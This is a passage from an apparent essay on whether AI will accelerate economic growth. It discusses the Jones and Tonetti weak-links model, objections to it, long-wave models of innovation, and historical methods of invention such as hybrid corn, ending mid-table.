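A 19% gain spread over 20 years would add less than one percentage point to annual growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19% from an essay Jones published that summer, although cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs in that essay. With that share, the formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

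These calculations hold the supply of every other task fixed, so they assume that the people AI replaces do no other work. If all of those people and their equipment moved into the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ). With σ at 0.3, unlimited software would then add about 3% to output, and unlimited cognitive work about 78%. The true figure depends on how many accountants and programmers could become electricians or nurses.

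The model's results also depend on σ, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3 in their March 2026 draft, the average in one survey of studies on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard such figures as upper limits for σ, because replacing labour with capital partly means giving whole tasks to machines, which is easier than substituting one task for another.

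Computers also suggest that σ is below 1. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that an ordinary desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income going to owners of computing equipment rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. When σ is below 1, as something becomes more plentiful, its price falls faster than its quantity rises. If σ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of computing relative to total output cuts its price by three quarters, so computing earns half its former share of income.

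By that calculation, computing's share of national income should have fallen almost to zero. It stayed at about 3% because businesses kept finding new tasks for computers. This history suggests that σ is below 1 but doesn't establish its exact value, because a lower σ with more new tasks would have produced the same share.

### Where American growth came from

Jones and Tonetti set out to explain total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after counting additional workers and equipment. In American private business it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. They split it into a baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks along with any other general improvement, and a bonus from machines improving faster than people. The bonus applies only to the tasks that machines perform, so its weight is the share of income that goes to capital:

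productivity growth = baseline + capital share × machines' lead over people

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The baseline is close to zero, so nearly all the growth came from machines. Jones and Tonetti estimated the baseline from a standard measure of how effective labour is in production, which rose by 2.3% a year. Automation raises this measure even if nobody becomes more skilled, because the same workforce can concentrate on fewer tasks. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Dividing that by 1−σ, or 0.7, gives a gain of 2.4% a year, slightly more than the whole rise. The data already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate of today would write much better essays than one from 1950 if neither had a computer.

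Automating a task adds nothing to growth at first. A firm switches to a machine when it has just become as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving in a way that a worker would not have.

If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, even with machines improving just as fast at the tasks they already performed. The machines' output would have become so plentiful that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvement would hardly have mattered.

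The weakest part of this accounting is the estimated pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By this measure, machines performed a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the method a "heroic measurement". They found that if the true pace was half as fast, the minimum estimate of the machines' lead would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the baseline would rise to 1.1%. People and general improvements would then explain almost all the growth. The minimum lead across industries also fell from five points in their January draft to three in March.

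### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added an ideas production function in which research relies on the same tasks as the rest of the economy. Automation raises output, some of that output funds research, and new ideas improve machines enough for them to take over more tasks. In the model, ideas get harder to find at a rate equivalent to a β of 3, close to the value that Davidson and his co-authors used for research outside computing.

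One scenario continues the past, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 points. Jones calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. People get better at their tasks by only 0.5% a year in both, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. The March draft gives these results:

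| | The past continues | Moore's Law Everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Explosion | Only if machines eventually take over every task | Before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

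The fast scenario became faster over the spring, while the slow one barely changed. In slides from May 2026, Jones had growth starting at 4.7% and climbing to 13%, which it reaches by 2040 according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). That scenario starts with growth at more than twice its historical average, as if the whole economy had already switched to the computer industry's pace. Its dates would have to be later by however long that switch takes.

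In the long run, the outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they eventually do everything, output no longer needs people and growth explodes, even in the slow scenario. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), which summarizes a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts this about two centuries away. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. This is the final stage of Baumol's disease. In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it.

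### The race between automation and bottlenecks

In the model by Davidson and his co-authors, automation can overcome weak links if it happens fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations give the required speed for the intermediate case.

Once machines are plentiful, output is limited by what people can do in the tasks left to them. That limit rises when people improve at those tasks, and it also rises when machines take over some of them, because the same people then have fewer tasks to cover. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the limit per worker rises by about x/(1−σ). Growth can explode if

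people's improvement + x/(1−σ) > growth of output

With the historical figures, the left-hand side is 0.5% + 1.7%/0.7, or 2.9%. Output grew by about 3% a year, so the American economy has been almost exactly on the boundary. It would have crossed the boundary if automation had advanced by 1.8% a year instead of 1.7%. At the computer industry's rate of about 4%, the left-hand side is 6.2%, about twice the 3% that an explosion requires. A lower σ makes the condition harder to meet. If σ is 0.2, automation has to advance by 2% a year.

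The explosion is still far off when the boundary is crossed. If x is constant, the limit rises at a steady rate, so growth can keep accelerating only if x keeps rising. In the model, x rises as new ideas make more machines competitive with people. Even at twice the required strength, this process takes about 40 years to remove the weak links.

The slow scenario falls just short of the boundary, and its eventual growth rate is extremely sensitive to small changes. With a feedback strength of 0.95, where 1 marks the boundary, and population growth of 1% a year, economic growth would eventually settle at 19% a year. At a strength of 0.9, it would settle at 9%. If the population stopped growing, the eventual rate would be zero. Projections for the next few decades are much less sensitive, because growth approaches its long-run rate so slowly.

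This also explains much of the gap between reaching infinity in six years and in 40. The six-year simulation began with software research fully automated, while in Jones and Tonetti's model machines take over tasks from people one at a time. Their model also has a single stock of ideas that runs out quickly, with no exception for software or hardware.

### Objections to the slow path

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises five features of the model, including that single stock of ideas. AI research cannot speed itself up in the model, because an idea about AI has the same effect as any other. This is a real omission, as the model of Davidson and his co-authors shows, although gains confined to AI research would still do little for growth. Coey was responding to the January draft, which projected output only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might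 become detectable after 2100.

Coey also expects companies to direct innovation at the bottlenecks, where a solution would be most valuable. In the model, new ideas improve machines equally in all tasks. But companies had the same incentive after 1950, and machines still took over only about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate that already includes any success companies had at solving bottlenecks. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes the search for solutions more effective than it used to be.

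Coey doubts that the parameters of the ideas production function would stay the same once AI helps scientists find, combine and test ideas. A modest change would have large effects. If β fell from 3 to 2 and nothing else changed, the feedback strength in the slow scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, well into the explosive range. Coey concedes that the evidence for such a change is still anecdotal.

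The other two objections concern people. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model, meaning AI systems that a company can multiply by investing in them. But the model already counts AI that performs a human task as automation, so digital workers would mainly mean a higher x, at least for tasks on a computer. Coey also suggests that machines may make people better at the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. If this had been common, it should have shown up in the baseline, but the baseline was slightly negative. This reply depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates of past automation.

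So the main disagreement is about x. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He or she expects robots to match a typical worker in general physical labour around the end of the 2020s, and notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from modern AI. Once human labour is no longer the weak link, σ no longer matters in the same way, and other limits, such as energy, constrain growth.

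The forecast assumes that physical work will follow the same path as cognitive work, where AI has improved quickly on many tests. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after autonomous vehicles completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Robots that learn general skills could go from demonstration to widespread use much faster, but rapid progress on cognitive tests does not show that they will.

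Jones and Tonetti list jobs that may need people for decades, including calming a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor replies that machines will soon do whichever of these jobs the economy needs to grow. Rewiring is one of them, since factories and data centres need electricians. Chip factories don't depend on dementia care, but a richer society will still want it. If care stays slow and scarce while manufactured goods become almost free, care takes up a larger share of spending, and measured GDP growth slows even as robots multiply. Baumol's disease can therefore limit growth through what people want to buy as well as through what producers need.

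In Jones's later work, too, much depends on speed. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled the years to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the extreme one, it performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15% a year. Jones's essay on AI and the economic future allows for American growth above 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford University, but finished the essay before the company made contact.

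Other economists doubt that this could happen quickly, even though they expect rapid progress in AI itself. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. That would still be at least twice the historical rate of growth in income per person.

### Steady growth through several revolutions

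American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Depression and war caused large swings, but the arrival of electricity, the car, the computer and the internet did not change the long-run rate. American income is a cleaner measure of growth at the technological frontier than world GDP, which also reflects poorer countries catching up.

The weak-links model offers an explanation for steady growth. As machines improve at the tasks they already perform, those tasks become cheap and their share of income shrinks, so further improvements are worth less. Automating new tasks pushes the share back up. The two effects have roughly cancelled out, with capital's share at 35% in 1950 and 33% in both 1975 and 2000, before it rose to 42% by 2023. Machines could therefore keep adding about the same amount to growth, because each major technology automated just enough new tasks to replace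 the fading contribution of earlier ones. Jones accepts that AI may simply be the next such technology, needed to keep growth at 2%.

Long-wave theorists will recognise the idea that a technology loses its power to drive growth once it stops spreading to new tasks, even if engineers keep improving it. A technological revolution can therefore end before ideas or customers run out. But automation in the model proceeds smoothly, without cycles. ChatGPT's estimates for private business also show a fairly stable pace of automation since 1950, slightly slower after 2000, with no surge when computers spread, though estimates this rough could easily miss one.

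The model predicts a gradual acceleration rather than a sudden break. In the slow scenario, growth rises by half a percentage point over roughly half a century. Growth rates in the upswings and downswings that Korotayev and Tsirel found in the world economy differed by more than that, so a historian in 2075 could mistake the start of a permanent acceleration for an ordinary upswing. The three possible endings, in which people keep some tasks, almost none or none, would be indistinguishable in the growth figures for about 75 years.

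## Models in which ideas run out and innovation comes in waves

In the growth models of the last two sections, ideas get harder to find at a smooth rate, so there are no long waves for AI to end. Other models do produce waves, and most of them assume that each technology allows only a limited number of improvements. Growth slows as these run out and recovers when researchers open up a new field. Faster research opens new fields sooner but also exhausts them sooner.

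### Refining old technologies or looking for new ones

Jovanovic and Rob (1990), in *Long Waves and Short Waves*, modeled invention as a choice between exploring in the hope of a major discovery and refining existing discoveries. The model has only two parameters, which describe what researchers believe they might find and how much a new discovery costs relative to a refinement. If AI made both activities ten times cheaper, the relative cost would not change, and neither would the balance between exploring and refining. AI would shift that balance only if it were better at one activity than at the other.

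*Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?* (Olsson, 2001) offers a reason why the search for new technologies may also come in bursts. Radical innovation is expensive and risky, so entrepreneurs have little reason to attempt it while small improvements still pay well. But each improvement uses up some of the existing "technological opportunity", and profits and income growth fall towards zero. Radical innovation then becomes worth the risk, and a success creates new opportunity. This would explain why, as Perez claims, a new revolution begins only once the old one is exhausted, and why Kondratiev saw important inventions cluster in downswings.

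*Technological Opportunity and Growth* (Olsson 2005) presents the full model, in which technological opportunity is a resource that can run out in the short run but renews itself in the long run. A larger research workforce has an uncertain effect on growth at first but eventually makes paradigm shifts more frequent. If AI simply added researchers, waves would therefore be shorter in this model.

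In Olsson's model, all researchers switch from refinement to radical innovation at the same moment, which is hard to believe. In *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, Growiec and Schumacher (2012) removed this feature by assuming that each extra researcher in an activity adds less than the one before. Some researchers then work on each kind of innovation at all times. Cycles can still occur, but growth can also be smooth, so exhaustible technologies do not necessarily produce waves.

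Growiec and Schumacher keep Olsson's basic accounting:

change in knowledge = refinements

change in opportunity = breakthroughs − refinements

A breakthrough adds nothing to productivity by itself. Growiec and Schumacher's 2007 draft of the paper gives the example of Richard Trevithick's 1804 steam locomotive, which was so heavy that it broke its rails. The economic benefits came from the many improvements that followed.

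The two equations imply that total refinements can never exceed the opportunities that existed at the start plus those added by breakthroughs since. As an invented example, suppose that 100 refinements are waiting to be made, breakthroughs add 2 more each year, and researchers make 5 a year. AI then speeds up breakthroughs, refinements, or both by a factor of ten.

| What AI speeds up | Improvements per year at first | Time until the stock runs out | Improvements per year afterwards |
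|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 33 years | 2 |
| Refinement | 50 | 2 years | 2 |
| Breakthroughs | 5 | Never | 5 |
| Both | 50 | 3 years 4 months | 20 |

AI that only refines ideas produces two years of very fast growth and then a slump. After 33 years, the economy has made the same number of improvements as it would have without AI, but it made most of them much earlier. AI that only makes breakthroughs prevents the slump but leaves growth at 5 improvements a year, because ideas pile up faster than anyone can develop them.

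The example exaggerates the contrast, because in Growiec and Schumacher's model refinement slows gradually as opportunities for it shrink, and a larger stock of knowledge makes breakthroughs easier. Faster refinement would therefore bring forward some breakthroughs, but it could not sustain growth indefinitely if breakthroughs stopped.

### How faster research could shorten the waves

*Is the Long Wave Getting Shorter?* (Dowling, 2003) contains the model that addresses this question most directly. It assumes that each major technology allows a fixed number of profitable innovations. The pace of innovation depends on the number of researchers, their productivity and the share of those innovations still to be made. Progress follows an S-curve, because researchers know little about the technology at first and have few innovations left to make at the end. With 1,000 possible innovations and illustrative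 values for the other parameters, the first wave lasts 64 years.

Dowling then let researchers carry some of their knowledge over to the next technology, where it is a tenth as useful as knowledge gained in that technology itself. This is enough to make each wave last about half as long as the one before. The slumps between waves also become shorter and milder, because more productive researchers need less time to find the next technology. The halving could not continue forever under these assumptions, because each completed technology adds the same amount to researchers' productivity, and that amount is a shrinking percentage of the total.

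If AI doubled the speed of research but the next technology allowed twice as many innovations, the wave would last about as long as before. Dowling had no estimate of how much knowledge carries over from one technology to the next. The historical evidence is mixed. By Perez's dates, the gaps between technological revolutions shrank twice, as the model would predict, but the latest gap was the longest.

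The model also gives a reason for the waiting rule. Even if someone discovers the next technology early, most entrepreneurs stay with the old one because they know so much more about it. They switch only when the old technology has so few possibilities left that their experience no longer makes up for the shortage. AI could weaken this attachment if it learned a new field as quickly as it could exploit what it knew about an old one. Researchers would then have reason to switch as soon as a new technology appeared, long before the old one was exhausted. Dowling's model doesn't cover what would happen next, since it allows only one leading technology at a time.

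### Waves caused by overshooting

Innovation can rise and fall even if no technology runs out. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) uses an ideas production function like those in the previous sections, but some existing knowledge becomes obsolete in each period. When there is a lot of knowledge, new ideas are hard to find and may not replace what becomes obsolete. If they don't, the stock of useful knowledge falls, and ideas become easier to find again. If the discovery of ideas responds strongly enough to these changes, the stock overshoots its trend in one direction and then in the other.

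In the simplest version of the model, spending on research has no effect and only the number of researchers matters. If y is the stock of knowledge relative to its trend, then

next y = a·y + (1−a)·y^(1−β)

where a is roughly the fraction of knowledge that survives from one period to the next, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose that half of all knowledge becomes obsolete in each period and that β is 4.5. When knowledge is 33% above trend, the surviving half amounts to 66% of the trend level. Ideas are so hard to find that researchers add only another 19%, which leaves knowledge 15% below trend. In the next period 42% survives, but ideas are now much easier to find and researchers add 91%. Knowledge is back at 33% above trend, and the cycle repeats.

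Le Van and colleagues proved that such cycles exist for some parameter values. They did not estimate any real cycle, and they describe their more extreme cases as a theoretical stress test. If half of all knowledge becomes obsolete in each period, cycles require a β of about 4. The estimate for the American economy is 3.1, and at that value the model economy returns to steady growth after a disturbance. If only 2% of knowledge became obsolete in each period, β would have to be nearly 100. They also proved that cycles of any length exist when β is above about 7.6, but nearby paths move away from some of these cycles, so an economy would follow one only if it started exactly on it.

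The cycle in the example lasts two periods, so it would match a long wave only if each period lasted about 25 years. Losing half of all useful knowledge in that time is conceivable, since that is less than 3% a year. But a change in knowledge would also have to take 25 years to affect researchers, which is much harder to justify.

Faster research is largely irrelevant to these cycles, since research efficiency does not appear in the condition for them. In one simulation, doubling research efficiency raised the growth of knowledge by up to 2.7 percentage points in the first ten years but did not affect long-run growth. AI could prevent such cycles by lowering β, or create them by making existing knowledge obsolete faster. With β at the American estimate, the condition for cycles holds once nearly two thirds of knowledge becomes obsolete in each period. Le Van and colleagues leave the effects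 of AI to future research.

### Whether AI would favour refinement

If breakthroughs matter more for the long waves than refinements do, the direction of AI research is as important as its speed. Companies choose that direction partly based on what is profitable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that innovate by combining existing ideas and decide how far apart those ideas should be. Combining ideas from distant fields succeeds less often, but a success adds more to knowledge and earns a larger profit, which the innovator keeps only until a rival produces something better.

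AI makes every combination easier and helps most with the distant ones, so at first companies try more distant combinations. But AI also helps their rivals, and a distant combination opens up more opportunities for those rivals, who then displace the innovator sooner. This hardly matters when innovations are rare, because most of the lost profit would have come far in the future and is worth little today. If innovations are frequent, the danger of displacement outweighs the benefit of AI's help, and companies retreat to smaller steps that open up fewer opportunities for rivals.

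Smaller steps need not slow growth, because companies also take more of them. In the main simulation, ambition peaks when AI performs about 80% of research tasks, but the growth of knowledge keeps speeding up until full automation. Growth slows only under a second set of assumptions, in which distant combinations bring larger gains and more opportunities for rivals, and new companies crowd each other less. Ambition then peaks at 25% automation, and knowledge grows fastest at about 70%. Above 70%, the increase in the number of innovations no longer makes up for their smaller size.

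These percentages come from illustrative parameters, and more automation makes companies less ambitious only if distant combinations open up more opportunities than nearby ones. The model also has no stock of ideas that can run out, so it produces no waves by itself. Combined with Growiec and Schumacher's accounting, however, it suggests one way AI could cause ideas to run out. Competition could steer automated research towards refinement even if AI were capable of finding new paradigms. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer patents might help in that case.

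Other work on the direction of research has mixed findings. According to the review by Bazzichi and colleagues, the economist Joshua Gans found the opposite pattern in 2025, in which modest AI encourages incremental research and only very capable AI encourages novelty. Hao and co-authors studied scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. But after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structure had been unknown.

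The line between finding new paradigms and refining known ideas may be less sharp than it is in these models. Bardhi and Callander (2026), in *Recombinant Search*, found that the best way to explore unknown combinations of ideas is step by step, pairing each novelty in one field with something already well understood in another. Follow-up research on known ideas helps researchers predict which new ones will work. If new paradigms emerge this gradually, AI that is good at refinement could help find them.

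### Shortening, hiding and abolishing a wave

Research is only one part of a technological revolution, because people also have to build the new industries and adjust to them. Suppose, for illustration, that a 50-year wave consists of 20 years of research followed by 30 years of building and adjustment. If AI makes research ten times faster, the research stage shrinks to 2 years and the wave to 32. Even instantaneous research would leave a wave of 30 years. Making building and adjustment ten times faster instead would shorten the wave more, to 23 years, and speeding up both stages would shorten it to 5.

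If each technological revolution began only after the previous one ended, growth would still come in waves, even if AI made them shorter. Suppose instead that AI finds new paradigms so easily that a revolution starts every 5 years. If each one lasts 32 years, about six are under way at any time, and the growth of newer revolutions offsets the decline of older ones. If each revolution's contribution to growth rises steadily for 16 years and then falls steadily for another 16, the total varies by only about 2%. Economists would see no waves in GDP, although every technology would still mature and run out of potential.

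Such an economy's growth rate depends on the size of its revolutions and the interval between them. In the following table, a revolution of the usual size eventually raises output by 64%, equivalent to 1% growth a year for 50 years.

| Case | Length of a wave | Interval between revolutions | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 years | 50 years | 1% a year |
| Research ten times faster | 32 years | 32 years | 1.6% a year |
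| Overlapping revolutions of the usual size | 32 years | 5 years | About 10% a year |
| Overlapping revolutions that each add 5% | 32 years | 5 years | 1% a year |

Growth does not explode in any of these cases. It would keep accelerating only if the revolutions kept coming closer together or getting larger. An economy with overlapping revolutions might grow no faster than before if AI merely divided the same progress into smaller revolutions.

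For overlapping revolutions to produce rapid growth, the economy would have to build for several at once. If a new revolution began every 5 years and each took 30 years of building, six would be in the building stage at the same time, compared with an average of 0.6 before AI. The economy would therefore need ten times as much capacity to build factories, train workers and rewrite rules, unless each revolution required less of this work. Faster research alone can shorten a wave, but smoothing growth by overlapping several waves of the same size also requires AI to expand or speed up the building.

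Total growth also stays smooth only if revolutions start at regular intervals. If they started at random, 5 years apart on average, growth would typically deviate from its average by almost half of that average. Several might start close together, followed by a long gap, and growth would rise and fall in irregular waves. Slutsky produced waves in the same way by taking moving averages of random numbers. AI that found new paradigms often but unpredictably could therefore replace regular waves with irregular ones.

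AI would end the waves only if it created new technological opportunities as fast as refinement used them up. Growth would then never have to recover from the exhaustion of existing technologies. This would require a method that kept finding new paradigms indefinitely, since neither faster refinement nor an occasional breakthrough would be enough.

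## Earlier methods of invention: the industrial laboratory and hybrid corn

Since the nineteenth century, several techniques have each made a whole class of new inventions easier to produce. Economists call such a technique a method of invention, and AI would be another. If technologies continued to mature and run out of potential after each earlier method appeared, they may do so after AI too.

The standard example is hybrid corn. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) called it "an invention of a method of inventing" because it gave American breeders a procedure for creating new varieties, not just one better plant.

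### Breeding corn one region at a time

To make a hybrid, breeders fertilise corn plants with their own pollen for at least four years and discard the poor ones. The resulting inbred lines are weak, but crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigour, and some of the offspring yield more than ordinary corn. The botanist George Shull proposed this method in 1908. At first the seed was too expensive, because it grew on a weak inbred parent. In 1918 Donald Jones, at a Connecticut research station, suggested crossing two hybrids, so that the seed would grow on a vigorous plant. Hybrids eventually outyielded ordinary corn by about 15 to 20%.

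A hybrid that suits Iowa may fail in Georgia, where the growing season, insects and diseases are different. Breeders therefore had to repeat the work for each area. To trace the results, Griliches collected figures on the share of corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed, and fitted an S-curve to each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

share in year t = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

K is the ceiling, b is the speed of adoption and a fixes the curve's position in time. Griliches took the year in which an area reached 10% of its ceiling as the date when good hybrids became available there. These are the results for four states:

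| State | Year hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling | Years from 12% to 88% of the ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn land) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 9 | 94% |
| Texas | 1944 | 7 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8 | 80% |

Georgia's farmers started growing hybrid corn 12 years after Iowa's, mostly because they lacked suitable seed. Griliches pointed out in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that good hybrids began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas with the most corn, where they expected the largest profits, and public research stations in much of the South had produced few useful hybrids. Hybrids spread faster from east to west than from north to south because places at the same latitude have growing seasons of similar length.

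After farmers adopted hybrid corn, breeders kept using the method to replace old hybrids with better ones. In one Iowa district, the number of producers entering the official yield test rose from 5 in 1935 to 50 in 1941. But farmers could gain from switching to hybrids only once. By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt grew hybrids, so further progress there had to come from better varieties. Breeders could use the method to produce new varieties indefinitely, but corn was among the cases in which Bloom and his co-authors later found research productivity falling, meaning that each further increase in yield took more research.

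### The laboratory and the professional inventor

The industrial research laboratory, where a company pays scientists to invent full time, affected far more of the economy than hybrid corn did. German dye companies were among the first to build such laboratories in the late nineteenth century. Thomas Edison opened a workshop devoted to invention at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876, and General Electric founded its research laboratory in 1900.

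In "The Nineteenth Century", a chapter of *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "the invention of the method of invention" the century's greatest invention, ahead of the railway or the telegraph. People had taken about a thousand years to develop writing and about a hundred to develop the steam engine, but by the nineteenth century they expected technology to change and set out to change it. The new method turned scientific discoveries into inventions by attacking the difficulties in between one after another. Whitehead gave most of the credit to German universities and technical schools, which trained professionals instead of waiting for "the occasional genius".

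He also saw a drawback in systematic research. In the last twenty years of the century, he thought, it advanced every branch of science, often rapidly, but mostly within ideas that scientists already accepted. In terms of the models with exhaustible technologies, the professionals were better at refinement than at breakthroughs. His judgement was about scientific thought, and it doesn't hold for all later industrial research. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, produced the transistor in 1947, which led to the computer revolution.

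### What Schumpeter expected

Schumpeter believed that organised research would change capitalism. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that innovation was becoming routine, and he described technological progress as the business of "teams of trained specialists who turn out what is required" (quoted in Langlois 2026). He expected that as more things could be calculated, the economy would have less need of the entrepreneur's flash of genius, just as modern armies had less need of a heroic commander.

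Schumpeter expected socialism to follow. If salaried specialists could produce innovations on demand, they could do so for a state as well as for shareholders, and growth would no longer require private ownership. He also thought capitalism would lose its defenders. Sobel and Clemens (2022), in *The Essential Joseph Schumpeter*, explain that he expected large firms to replace small business owners, who felt a personal stake in the system, with managers, employees and shareholders who would not.

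Large companies did expand their research, but socialism did not replace capitalism in the United States or western Europe. Kingston (2024), in *Schumpeter's vision*, credits Schumpeter with foreseeing capitalism's internal decay, though not what would come after it. Langlois thinks Schumpeter was also wrong about innovation. According to Langlois, corporate laboratories produced many important ideas but only a few innovations, meaning ideas that someone turned into a successful product or process. Companies cannot use science to predict what customers will want or which existing technologies would work well together. People find that out by trial and error, often from experience that nobody has written down.

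Langlois's argument also counts against the idea that AI could work out the next technological revolution from published science. It applies less to AI systems that can run experiments, sell products and learn from the results, since they could acquire practical knowledge the way people do. They would still have to wait for experiments to finish and customers to respond.

Schumpeter's 1942 prediction is also weaker evidence about laboratories than it may seem, because he extrapolated it from a trend towards large organisations rather than from what American laboratories had achieved. Langlois found the same argument in the 1926 edition of an earlier book by Schumpeter, and the core of it in an essay from 1920–21. The economist Christopher Freeman thought that the prediction reflected the growth of corporate research between the world wars, but most of that growth came after the essay.

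The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the theory he had published three years earlier, in which clusters of innovations cause the long waves. If research teams delivered innovations steadily, the waves should have smoothed out. By Perez's dates, the waves did not even get shorter. Her longest gap between technological revolutions came before the computer revolution, when companies had far more laboratories than in any earlier period.

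### Why a better method might produce one more wave

Defenders of the long-wave framework can point out that technological revolutions continued to arrive, mature and give way to others even as earlier methods of invention increased what researchers could do. They can infer that AI would need some property those methods lacked to break the pattern.

Darby and Zucker, in *Grilichesian Breakthroughs*, describe two other methods of invention: recombinant DNA, from which the biotechnology industry developed, and scanning probe microscopy, which played much the same role in nanotechnology. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, compare hybrid corn with the later breeding of modern crop varieties for developing countries. These methods transformed particular fields, but none gave the whole economy a permanently higher growth rate.

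Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a new emerging technological paradigm*, fit AI into long-wave theory. They describe AI as a method of invention and still expect a new paradigm every 50 or 60 years. New and small companies lead while a paradigm is emerging, and large established ones take over once it has settled down. The routine innovation that Schumpeter described belongs to this later phase. On this account, he may have mistaken the phase for a permanent change in capitalism.

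The ideas production function suggests a reason why a method of invention might be absorbed into a wave. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb, which stopped adding to productivity growth once everyone had it, with methods of invention such as the compound microscope, whose effect on growth lasts longer. But "longer" need not mean "forever". With a term E for the efficiency of research, the function becomes

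growth rate of A = E × R × A^(−β)

Suppose again that β is 3 and that research effort, R, grows by 4.5% a year, just enough to keep the stock of ideas, A, and hence productivity growing by 1.5%. A new method of invention then doubles E. Growth jumps to 3%, but the faster growth also makes new ideas harder to find at a faster rate, so growth falls to 2% after 15 years and 1.6% after 50. Growth eventually returns to 1.5%, with the stock of ideas 26% larger than it would have been without the new method.

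A surge in growth that fades over half a century looks much like a long wave. The equation shows that even a large improvement in research can raise growth only temporarily, but it does not explain why another surge should follow.

The historical inference also has two weaknesses. By Perez's count, only two revolutions have begun since the industrial laboratory appeared, too few to establish a rule. And no one knows how the economy would have grown without laboratories. American growth stayed steady even though ideas became harder to find, so organised research may have prevented a slowdown. If so, methods of invention have a large effect that can't be seen in the growth rate alone.

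### Better tools or more researchers

The usual reply is that all these methods still needed people to use them. Biologists had to operate the microscopes, and a company that wanted a second breeding programme had to hire more breeders. AI that could do a researcher's whole job would increase R as well as E, because a company could run as many copies as its computers allowed.

The laboratory is a partial exception because it also increased the number of researchers. It gave scientists careers in industry and gave companies a way to turn money into research. But the new researchers still came from a limited population and needed many years of education.

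A one-time increase in R has the same effect in the equation as a one-time increase in E. If AI made the research workforce a thousand times larger, and the workforce then grew at its old rate, the stock of ideas would eventually be ten times what it would otherwise have been, because β is 3 and the cube root of a thousand is ten. But productivity growth would still return to 1.5% a year. For it to stay higher, research effort has to keep growing faster. If research effort grew by 9% a year instead of 4.5%, productivity growth would settle at 3%.

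The case for AI as an exception therefore depends on continued growth in the number of machine researchers. Rising output could fund more computers to run them, which is the feedback loop in models of explosive growth. Earlier methods of invention had only a weak version of this loop. Higher corn yields made farmers richer but did not directly produce more corn breeders.

Hybrid corn also suggests that when research depends on slow physical processes, more researchers can run more projects at once but can't make each one much faster. The South would probably have had good hybrids earlier if more breeders had worked on them, and cheap machine researchers might have made it worthwhile to develop hybrids for small markets. But inbreeding took at least four years however many people worked on it, and breeders then had to test the new hybrids in the field.

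### Deep learning as a method of invention

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) applied Griliches's idea to deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. They asked separately whether a technology is useful in most sectors, as a general-purpose technology is, and whether it changes how researchers invent.

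| | Narrow use | Use in most sectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Fixed industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving vehicles |
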